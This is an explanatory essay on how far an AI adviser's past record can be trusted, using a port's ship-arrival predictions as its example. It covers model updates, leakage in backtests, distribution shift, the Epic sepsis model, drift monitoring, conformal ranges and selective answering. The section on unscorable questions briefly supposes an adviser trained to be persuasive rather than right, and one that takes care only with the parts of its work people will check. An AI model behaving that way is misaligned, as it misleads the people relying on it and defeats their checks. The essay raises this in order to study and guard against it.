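The effect at a real port could be smaller. The AI in the game failed on objects that shared two or three visible features, so its weaknesses were easy to learn, and planners' impressions of a language model are probably vaguer. The teams' performance also steadied some time after the update. But those workers learned at once whether each decision had been right, whereas the planners have to wait for the ship to find out.

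New errors were common in the ordinary classifiers of the time. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, trained replacements on 5,000, and compared them on predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The replacements were better at every task, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The researchers' remedy was to change what training penalises. If L is the usual penalty for a wrong or unconfident answer, they minimised

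L + λ × (L on the examples that the old version got right)

When λ is 1, a mistake on one of those examples carries twice the penalty of the same mistake elsewhere. A moderate λ removed some new errors with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot.

### New errors in language models

Language model researchers call new errors *negative flips*. The negative flip rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of answers the old version got right, which for the port is 10/180, or 5.6%. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found a similar rate when it asked successive Gemini models to judge how relevant documents were to search queries. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 but got 5.7% of the older version's correct judgements wrong. The rate also varied with the prompt. Between Gemini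 2.5 Flash and 3.5, it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another that used a scoring rubric. A rate measured elsewhere may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for the port's own questions and instructions.

Some of these flips could be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) avoided this by having each version always choose its most probable next word. If the port can't do that, it could put its questions to the old version twice. If the old version gets four questions wrong the second time that it got right the first, the update probably didn't cause all ten of the new version's errors. The paper found no single warning sign that predicts across tasks which answers an update will break, so the port can't rely on one to tell which ships to worry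 about.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one or by combining several models, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). Another approach is to keep the old version running and choose between the two answers case by case. The port can do a simple version of this, but only while the developer still offers both models. If it asks both about every ship and a planner checks only the ships on which they disagree, the planner will check 26 ships in 200. If the planner gets those right, 4 errors remain, compared with 14 from the new version alone.

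The same count of repaired and broken answers also works when something other than the model changes. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies it to systems whose search component is replaced. The port could use it too when it connects a new feed of shipping notices.

### Re-running old questions

The new version was right about 93% of the 200 old ships but only 80% of the 30 new ones. An adviser with a long-run accuracy of 93% would do that badly on 30 ships only about 2% of the time. The new ships may have been harder, or the new version may already have had some information about the old ones.

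Testing a forecaster on past events is called *backtesting*. When weather services change a forecasting model, they run the new version on past years' weather, starting each run from the observations available at the time. This gives the new version a long record before it has made many live forecasts. A traditional weather model works from physical equations and doesn't store what the weather was on past days. A language model's training text, however, may include the outcome of the event it is supposed to predict, or news that gives the outcome away, a problem called *leakage*. Even if the new adviser's training data doesn't include a particular ship's arrival time, reports of a dock strike in July would give it a large advantage in predicting that month's arrivals.

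Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways leakage can survive precautions. Testing a model only on events after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data is supposed to end, may not prevent leakage, because developers publish cutoffs as a rough guide for users. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, yet when the system prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model named the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The researchers concede that it might have guessed, since people were already discussing a visit in October. They consider a model's release date a much safer limit.

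Web search can also leak later information, even when the tester restricts it to old pages. Pages change without getting a new date, and today's search engine ranks old pages using what people have since found important. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, had flaws of this sort. The port would make the same mistake if it tested the new version only on ships that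 were due last week and had already arrived, because none of them could be more than a week late.

They also warn that a model that seems to match human forecasters may just be repeating them, because many test questions come from sites where people post forecasts. In the port's case, the saved documents might contain the planners' own estimates. Another of their warnings is that many outcomes can depend on a single event. If a strike was threatened all summer and never happened, a version that simply assumed there would be no strike would look very accurate on the summer's ships by luck.

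Paleka and colleagues showed that leakage could have inflated the published scores of AI forecasters, but not that it had. The inflation is hard to measure. The usual check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, and to take better scores on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events after their cutoffs. The models could not have memorised any of these outcomes, but four of the five still did suspiciously better on the earlier ones. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months just after it ends than about later ones, and this produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage.

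A little leakage can also distort a score a lot. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so leakage multiplies the score by (1 − w)². Suppose that, without leakage, the new version would have given a ship a 60% chance of being late, and the ship was late. Its score should be 0.16. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the outcome would have brought.

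Zhang and Stadie give two ways to estimate the inflation. One is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, because a model's general knowledge should fade gradually, while its knowledge of outcomes stops there. The other is to compare the model with one whose training ended before any of the test events, which might be the port's old adviser. Suppose the new version has a Brier score of 0.06 on ships before its cutoff and 0.10 on later ones, while the old version scores 0.11 and 0.12 on the same groups. The new version does worse on the later ships by 0.04, and the old version by 0.01. If timing affects both versions equally, the other 0.03 is leakage, and without it the new version would score about 0.09 on the earlier ships.

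Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five other models that the usual check would have flagged. Backtests therefore have some value, though these methods can miss small effects.

The port's simplest protection against leakage is to test both versions on ships that have not yet arrived. Neither version can know the outcomes for the roughly 300 ships that arrive during the notice period. The old questions are still useful for finding new errors. Leakage usually helps the new version on these questions, so any that it gets wrong after the old version got them right deserve attention, and there may be more of them than the ten counted.

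### When an old record is too pessimistic

So far the danger has been that an old record flatters the new version. It can also make AI advisers look worse than they have become. The forecasting site Metaculus holds contests in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

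In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.0, meaning the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what actually happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026, a difference of about 0.3%, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the change came before spring 2026, when the bots scored −1.25. A port that ruled out AI forecasts for good after reading the 2025 results would have been relying on a record badly out of date within a year.

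These scores come from a changing group of bots and models, not one adviser. Only three names, pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot, appear in both the 2025 team and the spring 2026 team, and Metaculus lets bot makers change models even during a season. Three of the ten bots in the 2025 team were Metaculus's own, running OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. By spring 2026, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey were all using GPT-5.2 or later, nine of them GPT-5.4.

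The mix of questions had also changed. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots lost by 32.9 points in 2025, fell from 21% of the bots' questions that season to 13% in spring 2026. That can explain only a small part of the change in the gap, because the gap on yes/no questions also narrowed, from 14.8 points in 2025 to 2.5 in spring 2026.

An adviser's ranking can become outdated even if the adviser doesn't change at all. Metaculus's GPT-4o bot placed 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 and, as Metaculus reported at the time, 82nd of 96 three quarters later. Its prompt and news source had changed slightly, and ranks depend on who else enters, but most of the fall probably came from better models joining the contest.

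People's opinions can lag behind the results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, arguing that an AI which follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. This is a fair worry, and close to the one about copying. But the company also cited the professionals' "large margin" over the bots on Metaculus, although the margin was 1.25 points in the most recent season, which had closed in April.

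Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thought that this had probably been true then but that AI was now close. (De Neufville had by then been working with a company that makes forecasting bots.)

### What a developer's past updates can show

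The Metaculus results justify expecting newer models to forecast better on the whole, but not expecting every update to bring an improvement. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran its house bots with the same prompt but different models. At the high reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 8.6, about the same as the much older o3 at 8.5. The margins of error overlap, so the order could be luck, but there is little sign in these scores that each version was clearly better than the last.

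A port that has tested several of a developer's updates on its own questions could estimate their average effect and how much that effect varies, and it needs both to set the discount. The estimates will be rough. The gain from 180 to 186 right answers is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5, and a port that changes models once a year will need years to collect more than a handful of comparisons.

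Even a good estimate might not change much. Suppose the developer's past updates raised accuracy by 2 points on average, and individual changes were typically within about 4 points of that average. The port would then expect 92% from the new version instead of 90%, and count the old record at one fifth as before. With 24 right out of 30, the estimated accuracy rises from 85% to 86%. If the new version later got 160 right out of 200, counting the old record at a fifth instead of ignoring it would move the estimate by less than two points.

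## What is a record worth on questions unlike those that built it?

A fixed snapshot keeps the port's adviser the same, but the ships it has to predict can still change. Suppose 160 of the 200 resolved questions were routine, and 40 were unusual because of a storm, a strike or a diverted route. The adviser got 152 of the routine ones right (95%) and 28 of the unusual ones (70%), which together make the familiar 180. Then a canal closes, and 60% of the port's questions become unusual. If the adviser is as accurate as before on each type, its expected accuracy is

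0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

The adviser has not got any worse, but the planners should now expect twice as many mistakes.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the questions or conditions that produced a record and those someone now wants advice on. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists several kinds, three of which matter most to the port.

| What changes | Technical name | Example at the port | What stays the same |
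|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of questions | Sub-population shift | More ships on diverted routes | The adviser's accuracy on each type |
| The base rate | Label shift | Fewer late ships overall | What late and punctual ships look like in the notices |
| The relation between evidence and outcome | Concept shift | The same notice now means something different | The notices themselves |

### Reweighting the record

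The 80% comes from *reweighting*, which weights each old answer by how much more or less common its type of question has become. Unusual questions have gone from 20% of the total to 60%, so each old answer to an unusual question counts three times and each old answer to a routine one counts half.

The reweighted 80% is less certain than the original 90% because it depends mainly on 40 answers. The Wilson interval for 28 right out of 40 is 55% to 82%, and a 95% interval for the reweighted figure is about 71% to 89%. About 83 answers collected during the crisis would have given the port as precise an estimate as reweighting all 200 old ones.

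A change in the mix of ships can also worsen calibration. If the adviser gave 90% confidence on every ship, it was well calibrated before the crisis but is overconfident during it, and its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.17. An adviser that gave 95% on routine ships and 70% on unusual ones would stay calibrated whatever the mix. The port should check calibration separately for each type of ship.

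The planners must sort the ships into routine and unusual using only what they knew before each one arrived. If they call a ship unusual because the adviser got it wrong, the adviser's accuracy on routine ships will look too high, and they won't be able to tell whether the next ship is routine.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose half the ships were late while the port was building the adviser's record, and the adviser was right about 90% of the late ships and 90% of the punctual ones. The port then dredges a deeper channel, after which only 8% of ships are late. If late ships still look the same in the shipping notices, the adviser is still right 90% of the time. But for every 1,000 ships, it now gives 72 correct warnings of a delay and 92 false ones, so only 44% of its warnings are correct, down from 90%.

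Bayes' rule corrects for this. The port multiplies the odds of a delay by the ratio of the new odds of lateness to the old odds. A 90% chance is odds of 9, and 9 × (8/92) / (50/50) is 0.78, or a 44% chance. The port needs only a rough count of recent late arrivals to do this.

### When the relation itself changes

Reweighting and Bayes' rule both assume that the evidence still means what it used to. Suppose shipping companies always sent a revised notice when a ship fell behind. Then the port starts charging for revisions, and the companies wait until the last moment to send them. The adviser still treats a ship without a revision as probably on time, so it predicts punctual arrivals for ships already a day behind.

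Reweighting would make the estimate worse here. Ships without revisions are now more common, so the port would give more weight to the earlier ones in the record. The adviser was usually right about those ships under the old rule, so reweighting would raise its estimated accuracy even as its real accuracy fell.

Advice can itself change how evidence relates to outcomes. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that this can happen when a predictor is brought into a decision, even if the cases stay the same. In financial markets, a signal loses its predictive power once enough traders act on it, as Etchepare notes in *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum*.

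After some of the crisis ships have arrived, the port can estimate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from the changed mix of ships. Suppose the adviser is right on 37 of 40 routine ships and 33 of 60 unusual ones, or 70% overall. The original record was 90%, and reweighting it to the new mix predicted 80%. Of the 20 points lost, 10 therefore come from the changed mix and 10 from lower accuracy within the types. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) develops a general version of this comparison, using old and new error rates on the kinds of case that both periods share.

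The second 10 points don't prove that the relation has changed. The unusual ships in the crisis may have been harder than those in earlier storms, which would be a change of mix within the type. With so few ships, the drop from 70% to 55% on unusual ones could also be luck.

Reweighting can't estimate the adviser's accuracy on a type of question that is missing from the record. Suppose hackers disable the port's booking system, and a fifth of its questions now concern ships with no booking data. If the rest divide equally between routine and unusual, the adviser should get 66% of all questions right on those two types alone (38% routine plus 28% unusual). Its accuracy on the new type could be anything, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 86%, and only judgement or new results can narrow that range.

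### The Epic Sepsis Model

A well-known case from medicine shows how much worse a model can perform in a new setting than its record suggests. Epic, whose software keeps medical records for about half of US patients, sells a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. The first version was a statistical formula, not a language model.

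The usual measure of such scores is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had developed and tested its model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had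 sepsis.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Those 183 were 7% of the patients with sepsis. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients, and it could not have raised the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account.

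Much of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team tested the model on different questions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. The case is not a pure example of distribution shift, because both the hospital and the definition of a correct answer changed.

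The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) shows how much the timing of predictions mattered in a later study of 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up the doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. A port would make the same mistake if it scored predictions made after the harbour master had rebooked the tugs.

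Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher rate of sepsis alone would not lower the AUROC, which measures how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

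Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the first version in all four systems. It also did nearly as well on predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

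Even so, a good record at one hospital did not show which alert threshold another should use. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have had far too many alerts or missed most of its cases. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

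### Language models under changed conditions

Language models can do better or worse on newer material even if nobody updates them. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 models on questions from 12 dated collections, such as patents, court opinions and medical papers. It then used each model's accuracy on one year's questions to predict its accuracy on a later year's. The predictions got worse as the gap between the years grew. Using only the most recent past year's accuracy, rather than the average of all past years, cut the average error by about a third.

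It was hard to guess whether a model would do better or worse on more recent material. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on it when matching scientific papers to their citations, but better when answering questions about the news. A port therefore has a reason to give old results less weight even if it never changes its adviser.

Models' rankings held up better than their scores. On monthly data, using the latest result improved predictions of accuracy but did not help pick the best model, largely because all the models got better or worse together. If a bad winter hurts both of the port's advisers equally, its planners can still trust last summer's ranking, but they can't count on the 90% accuracy recorded then.

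Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small models on real users' requests from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on requests from another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons against a model trained on matching requests. Between groups of users, the figure was 88%. Another language model judged which answer was better, so the figures don't measure accuracy, and a losing answer may still be perfectly usable. The results matter most to a port that trains a small model on its own planners' questions and then gives it to the customs office. A large general model might do better.

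The form of a question can also hide a decline in accuracy. *Test of Time* (2025) made two sets of questions from the same scientific papers. Models became clearly less accurate at filling in words missing from the text when the papers were published after their training data ended, but their accuracy did not drop on multi-step problems that a language model had written from the papers' content. Models could probably recognise the original wording of earlier papers but not the rewritten version, so the drop may come more from having no memorised text to draw on than from weaker reasoning.

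### How can a port notice a change?

The most direct way is to track the errors with a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. The port keeps a running total, adding 6 for each wrong answer and subtracting 1 for each right one. It never lets the total go below zero, and investigates when the total reaches 30. These numbers suit a port that wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. At 90%, ten answers typically add 6 and subtract 9, so the total tends to fall back towards zero, whereas at 80% they add 12 and subtract 8, so it climbs.

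If errors are unrelated, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 920 questions and takes about 60 questions on average to detect the fall to 80%. At five ships a day, that means a false alarm about every six months and an average delay of about 12 days. Raising the limit above 30 would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

Late outcomes add to the delay, as they do for discounting and Fixed Share. If the planners ask about each ship two weeks before it is due, the alarm comes after about 26 days. By then the adviser has given them about 130 answers at its new, lower accuracy. A bank that asks whether borrowers will repay five-year loans could wait years for the alarm.

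The port can get an earlier warning from things it sees immediately, such as the types of question and the adviser's answers. Under the old mix, a group of 20 ships would include 10 or more unusual ones only about 0.3% of the time. In the crisis, the port should expect 12, so it could notice the change within four days, before it had scored any answers.

Hospitals had such a warning when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of Epic sepsis alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first cases. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

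The researchers did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. A change in questions or answers is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Accuracy can also fall without a visible change in either. When the port began charging for revised notices, the adviser may have kept receiving notices and giving answers that looked ordinary.

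Useful advice can also make an adviser look worse. Suppose an adviser warns that 100 ships will be late, and 90 of them would be if the port did nothing. The port sends pilots out early and gets half of those 90 in on time. The adviser's record then shows 45 correct warnings out of 100. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect in hospital care. A model that had not changed seemed to get worse as clinicians prevented more of the illness it predicted.

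Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented cases back in, which requires a good estimate of how often the intervention works. The port could instead withhold the adviser's warnings on a few randomly chosen ships and see what happens. Doing this to patients raises ethical problems, but a port might accept it for ordinary cargo, though not for gas tankers.

### Ranges that adjust themselves

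If the adviser predicts how many hours late a ship will be, the port can put a range around each prediction. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of the range from past misses. With 200 past predictions and a target of 90%, the port sorts the misses from smallest to largest and takes the 181st, say 7 hours. The range then runs from 7 hours below each new prediction to 7 hours above it. If the new ship is effectively a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, the range will contain the true delay at least 90% of the time, however the adviser makes its predictions.

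A distribution shift breaks that promise. *Adaptive* conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), changes the width as results come in. In a common version, if q is the number of hours on either side of the prediction, the port updates it after each ship by

new q = old q + η × (miss − 0.1)

where "miss" is 1 if the true delay fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. If the step size η is 1 hour, q grows by 0.9 hours after each miss and shrinks by 0.1 after each success. The width settles only when there are nine successes for every miss, which is the 90% target.

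The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the ships. If no prediction can be wrong by more than 48 hours, there are no misses while q is above 48, so q shrinks. When q is below zero, every ship is a miss, so q grows. q therefore stays within limits, and because each miss or success moves it by a fixed amount, the number of misses can't stray far from 10% of the ships. The gap is at most (48 + η)/η ships. With η at 1, that is 49 ships, a large share of 200 but only about 1% of 5,000. With η at 6, it is 9 ships, but the range then grows by more than 5 hours on each side after every miss.

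*Green SARC* (2026) describes a system that predicts what AI agents' work will cost. Its fixed limit was based on short conversations, but the test used long ones. Costs stayed within the limit 98.8% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so the system was rejecting work unnecessarily. The adaptive version restored the figure to 90.0%.

The guarantee covers the average over time, not any particular day. The port's ranges could contain the truth 99% of the time in calm weather and 60% in storms and still average 90%, so a planner who relied on the 90% figure in a storm would be badly misled. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a method that limits errors over shorter periods and adapts when the size of the shifts changes.

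Forcing the long-run average too close to its target can make the daily ranges worse. Even if someone knew the exact chances and aimed to miss 100 ships in every 1,000, luck alone would typically move the number by about 9 or 10. To stay closer than that, a method must sometimes widen or narrow a range that was already right. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved that enforcing the target need not make the ranges worse by more than a constant factor, if the allowed gap from the target shrinks no faster than one divided by the square root of the number of questions. ("Coverage" means the share of ranges that contain the truth.) Guaranteeing a gap that shrinks faster makes the ranges less accurate when conditions are stable.

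Adaptive ranges also adjust more slowly when outcomes arrive late. Once the ranges widen, the planners can see that they should rely less on the adviser, but the widening doesn't improve its predictions.

### Questions that nobody can score

All these methods need the true answers eventually. Suppose the port's directors ask the adviser how much cargo will pass through in 2050, whether to build a second quay, and how to share berths fairly in a crisis. The cargo question has a true answer, but the directors will have retired before anyone knows it. If they build the quay, they will see what happens, but never what would have happened without it. The question about fairness may have no answer that everyone would accept as correct.

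The adviser has no record on such questions, and its 90% on berthing times is weak evidence about how it would do on any of them. Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem, because without results from the adviser itself, the formula gives the average for comparable advisers, which nobody has measured either.

*AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns of *epistemic misalignment*, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone detecting it. Developers improve an AI system by rewarding good answers, so they need some way of recognising them. They can run programs and score short-term forecasts, but for a philosophical argument or a proposed definition they may have to reward whatever people find helpful. People are poor judges of whether such an answer has clarified something or merely satisfied them, so the training could produce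 an adviser that is very persuasive and often wrong.

Using other AI systems as judges leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to know whether the judges are right. Forethought considers forecasting relatively safe and conceptual research the most worrying case. It places very long-run forecasts closer to conceptual research, because their answers exist but are hard to get.

How worrying this is depends on how good the tools become. If the lack of true answers keeps them mediocre, people may learn to treat them with caution. Forethought worries that developers will find training methods that make the tools very capable but aim them at slightly the wrong target. This is an argument about what could happen, and the article gives no measured case of it. Human philosophers and consultants also persuade people without having their answers scored, but they disagree with each other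 more often, whereas one AI adviser may give the same mistaken argument to millions of people.

### Partial substitutes for the truth

Even before outcomes are known, the port's directors can check whether the adviser's answers are consistent. If the adviser gives a 30% chance that cargo will double by 2040 and a 25% chance that it will double by 2050, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Inconsistent probabilities always add avoidable error. Suppose the adviser gives a 70% chance that cargo will double by 2050 and, when asked separately, a 40% chance that it won't. Lowering both numbers by 5 percentage points reduces the total squared error by 0.005 whether or not cargo doubles. The improvement is tiny because most of a forecast's quality doesn't depend on consistency, and even an adviser that gives 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite is perfectly consistent.

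Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests measuring how often AI systems contradict themselves when they talk to different audiences. The port could ask about the second quay once as a supporter of the plan and once as an opponent. If the adviser agrees both times, the directors should give its opinion very little weight. If it gives the same answer both times, it isn't simply flattering whoever asks, but it could still be wrong about the quay.

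Another substitute is to compare the adviser with skilled forecasters. *Proxy scoring* uses the combined forecast of a large group in place of the outcome. The newsletter Telling the Future reports that this and similar methods identify accurate forecasters almost as well as real outcomes do, and give results immediately.

But proxy scoring rewards agreement with the group even when the group is wrong. Suppose the true chance that cargo will double is 40%, the group says 20%, and the adviser says 40%. If the port scores forecasts as though the chance were 20%, the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.20, and a rival that copies the group gets 0.16, which is better because lower scores are better. With real outcomes, the adviser's expected score would be 0.24 and the rival's 0.28. The method therefore can't identify an adviser that has become better than the group. The evidence for proxy scoring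 also comes from questions that have since been resolved, and the group may be much less reliable about 2050.

The directors can also break a big question into parts, some of which they can check. The case for a second quay might depend on how much cargo a rival port handled last year, whether that port will get permission to expand by June, and how quickly trade will grow after that. They can look up the first and wait for the second. If the adviser has invented the cargo figure, they have reason to doubt the rest of its argument.

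But the third part may decide the matter, and the directors can't check it. An adviser can be right about next year's trade and wrong about the next 25 years, and if it could tell which parts people would check, it might take care only with those. Spot checks also miss a lot. If one of ten steps is wrong and the directors check three at random, they have a 30% chance of finding it. Even if they check every step, they may overlook something the adviser left out, such as what else the port could do with the money.

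There is little evidence about which ways of dividing up a question help people reach the truth, and Forethought's 2024 article calls for experiments on this. It also suggests backtesting capable models trained only on old text. For example, a model trained on text up to the end of 1995 could forecast trade in 2020, and the port could score the forecast today, provided that no later information had leaked into the training text. This would test a long-range forecasting method over 25 years, but the directors would still have to judge whether the next 25 years will resemble that period.

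## How does choosing which questions to answer distort a record?

The port's record of 180 right answers out of 200 leaves out 50 ships that the planners asked about and the adviser declined to make a prediction for. The 200 answers don't show how it would have done on those 50, so its accuracy on all 250 ships could be anywhere from 72%, if it would have been wrong about all 50, to 92%, if it would have been right about all of them. If it would have got half of them right, as expected from tossing a coin, its accuracy would be 82%.

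*Coverage* is the share of questions that an adviser answers, here 80%. If coverage is c and accuracy on the answered questions is a, accuracy on all the questions lies between

ca and ca + (1 − c)

The gap between these limits equals the share of questions the adviser declined. Unlike a margin of error, it doesn't shrink as the record grows. An adviser that answered 2,000 of 2,500 questions would still have a gap of 20 percentage points.

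Refusals are only one way for selection to get into a record:

- The adviser declines some questions.
- The user asks only some of the questions that come up.
- The developer publishes only some of its test results.
- Only some questions ever resolve.

### Comparing advisers that decline different amounts

An adviser can decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions it answers. If its confidence is any guide to accuracy, raising the threshold also lowers the error rate on the remaining answers. A *risk-coverage curve* plots this error rate, called *selective risk* (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, 2026), against coverage for every threshold.

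To draw the curve, the port needs a best guess and a confidence for every ship, including the 50 that the adviser declined. Suppose it gets them, and 25 of the 50 extra guesses are right.

| Ships answered, most confident first | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 2 | 2% |
| 125 | 50% | 4 | 3% |
| 200 | 80% | 20 | 10% |
| 250 | 100% | 45 | 18% |

If the adviser's confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, the error rate would be about 18% at every level of coverage.

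Suppose a rival adviser, asked about the same 250 ships, answers 125 and gets 116 right. Its accuracy is 93%, compared with the first adviser's 90%. But the first adviser is more accurate at equal coverage, since it was right on 97% of the 125 ships it was most confident about. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests scientific reasoning, makes this kind of comparison by reporting error rates at 80% and 90% coverage.

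The port could also compare the two advisers only on ships for which both gave an answer. This is fair too, but it only shows which adviser is better on ships that neither found too hard, and it gives the first adviser no credit for answering on 75 more. If the advisers had faced different ships, the port would have to adjust for difficulty as well as compare them at equal coverage.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average error rate over all levels of coverage. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends this measure for comparing systems whose underlying accuracy differs. But the area gives much more weight to mistakes on confident answers. With 250 ships, a mistake on the most confident answer adds about 1,500 times as much as one on the least confident. A port that always wants about 80% of its questions answered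 would learn more from the error rate at 80% coverage.

### Why an adviser should sometimes decline

Declining makes an adviser more useful if it declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong. In the example, 25 of the adviser's 45 errors would have been on the 50 ships it declined, so planners who look into those ships themselves deal with more than half of the errors. If the adviser had answered everything without stating its confidence, they would have had to check about 140 ships at random to find as many errors.

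This works even if the planners make some mistakes. If they get 40 of the 50 declined ships right, the port makes 30 mistakes in all, compared with 45 if it had followed the adviser's guess about every ship. An adviser that declined 50 ships at random would have helped much less, because its 200 answers would still contain about 36 errors.

But declining too often leaves the planners with most of the work. An adviser that answered only its 100 most confident questions would be right 98% of the time but leave the other 150 ships to them. Judging it only by accuracy on answered questions would encourage it to decline too often. Counting right answers out of all 250 would encourage it to guess when it should decline, because a guess might be right.

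### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Of ten prominent tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and scoring it as follows:

- right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
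- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points for answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects −0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

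The table applies the rule to the port's adviser at three levels of coverage.

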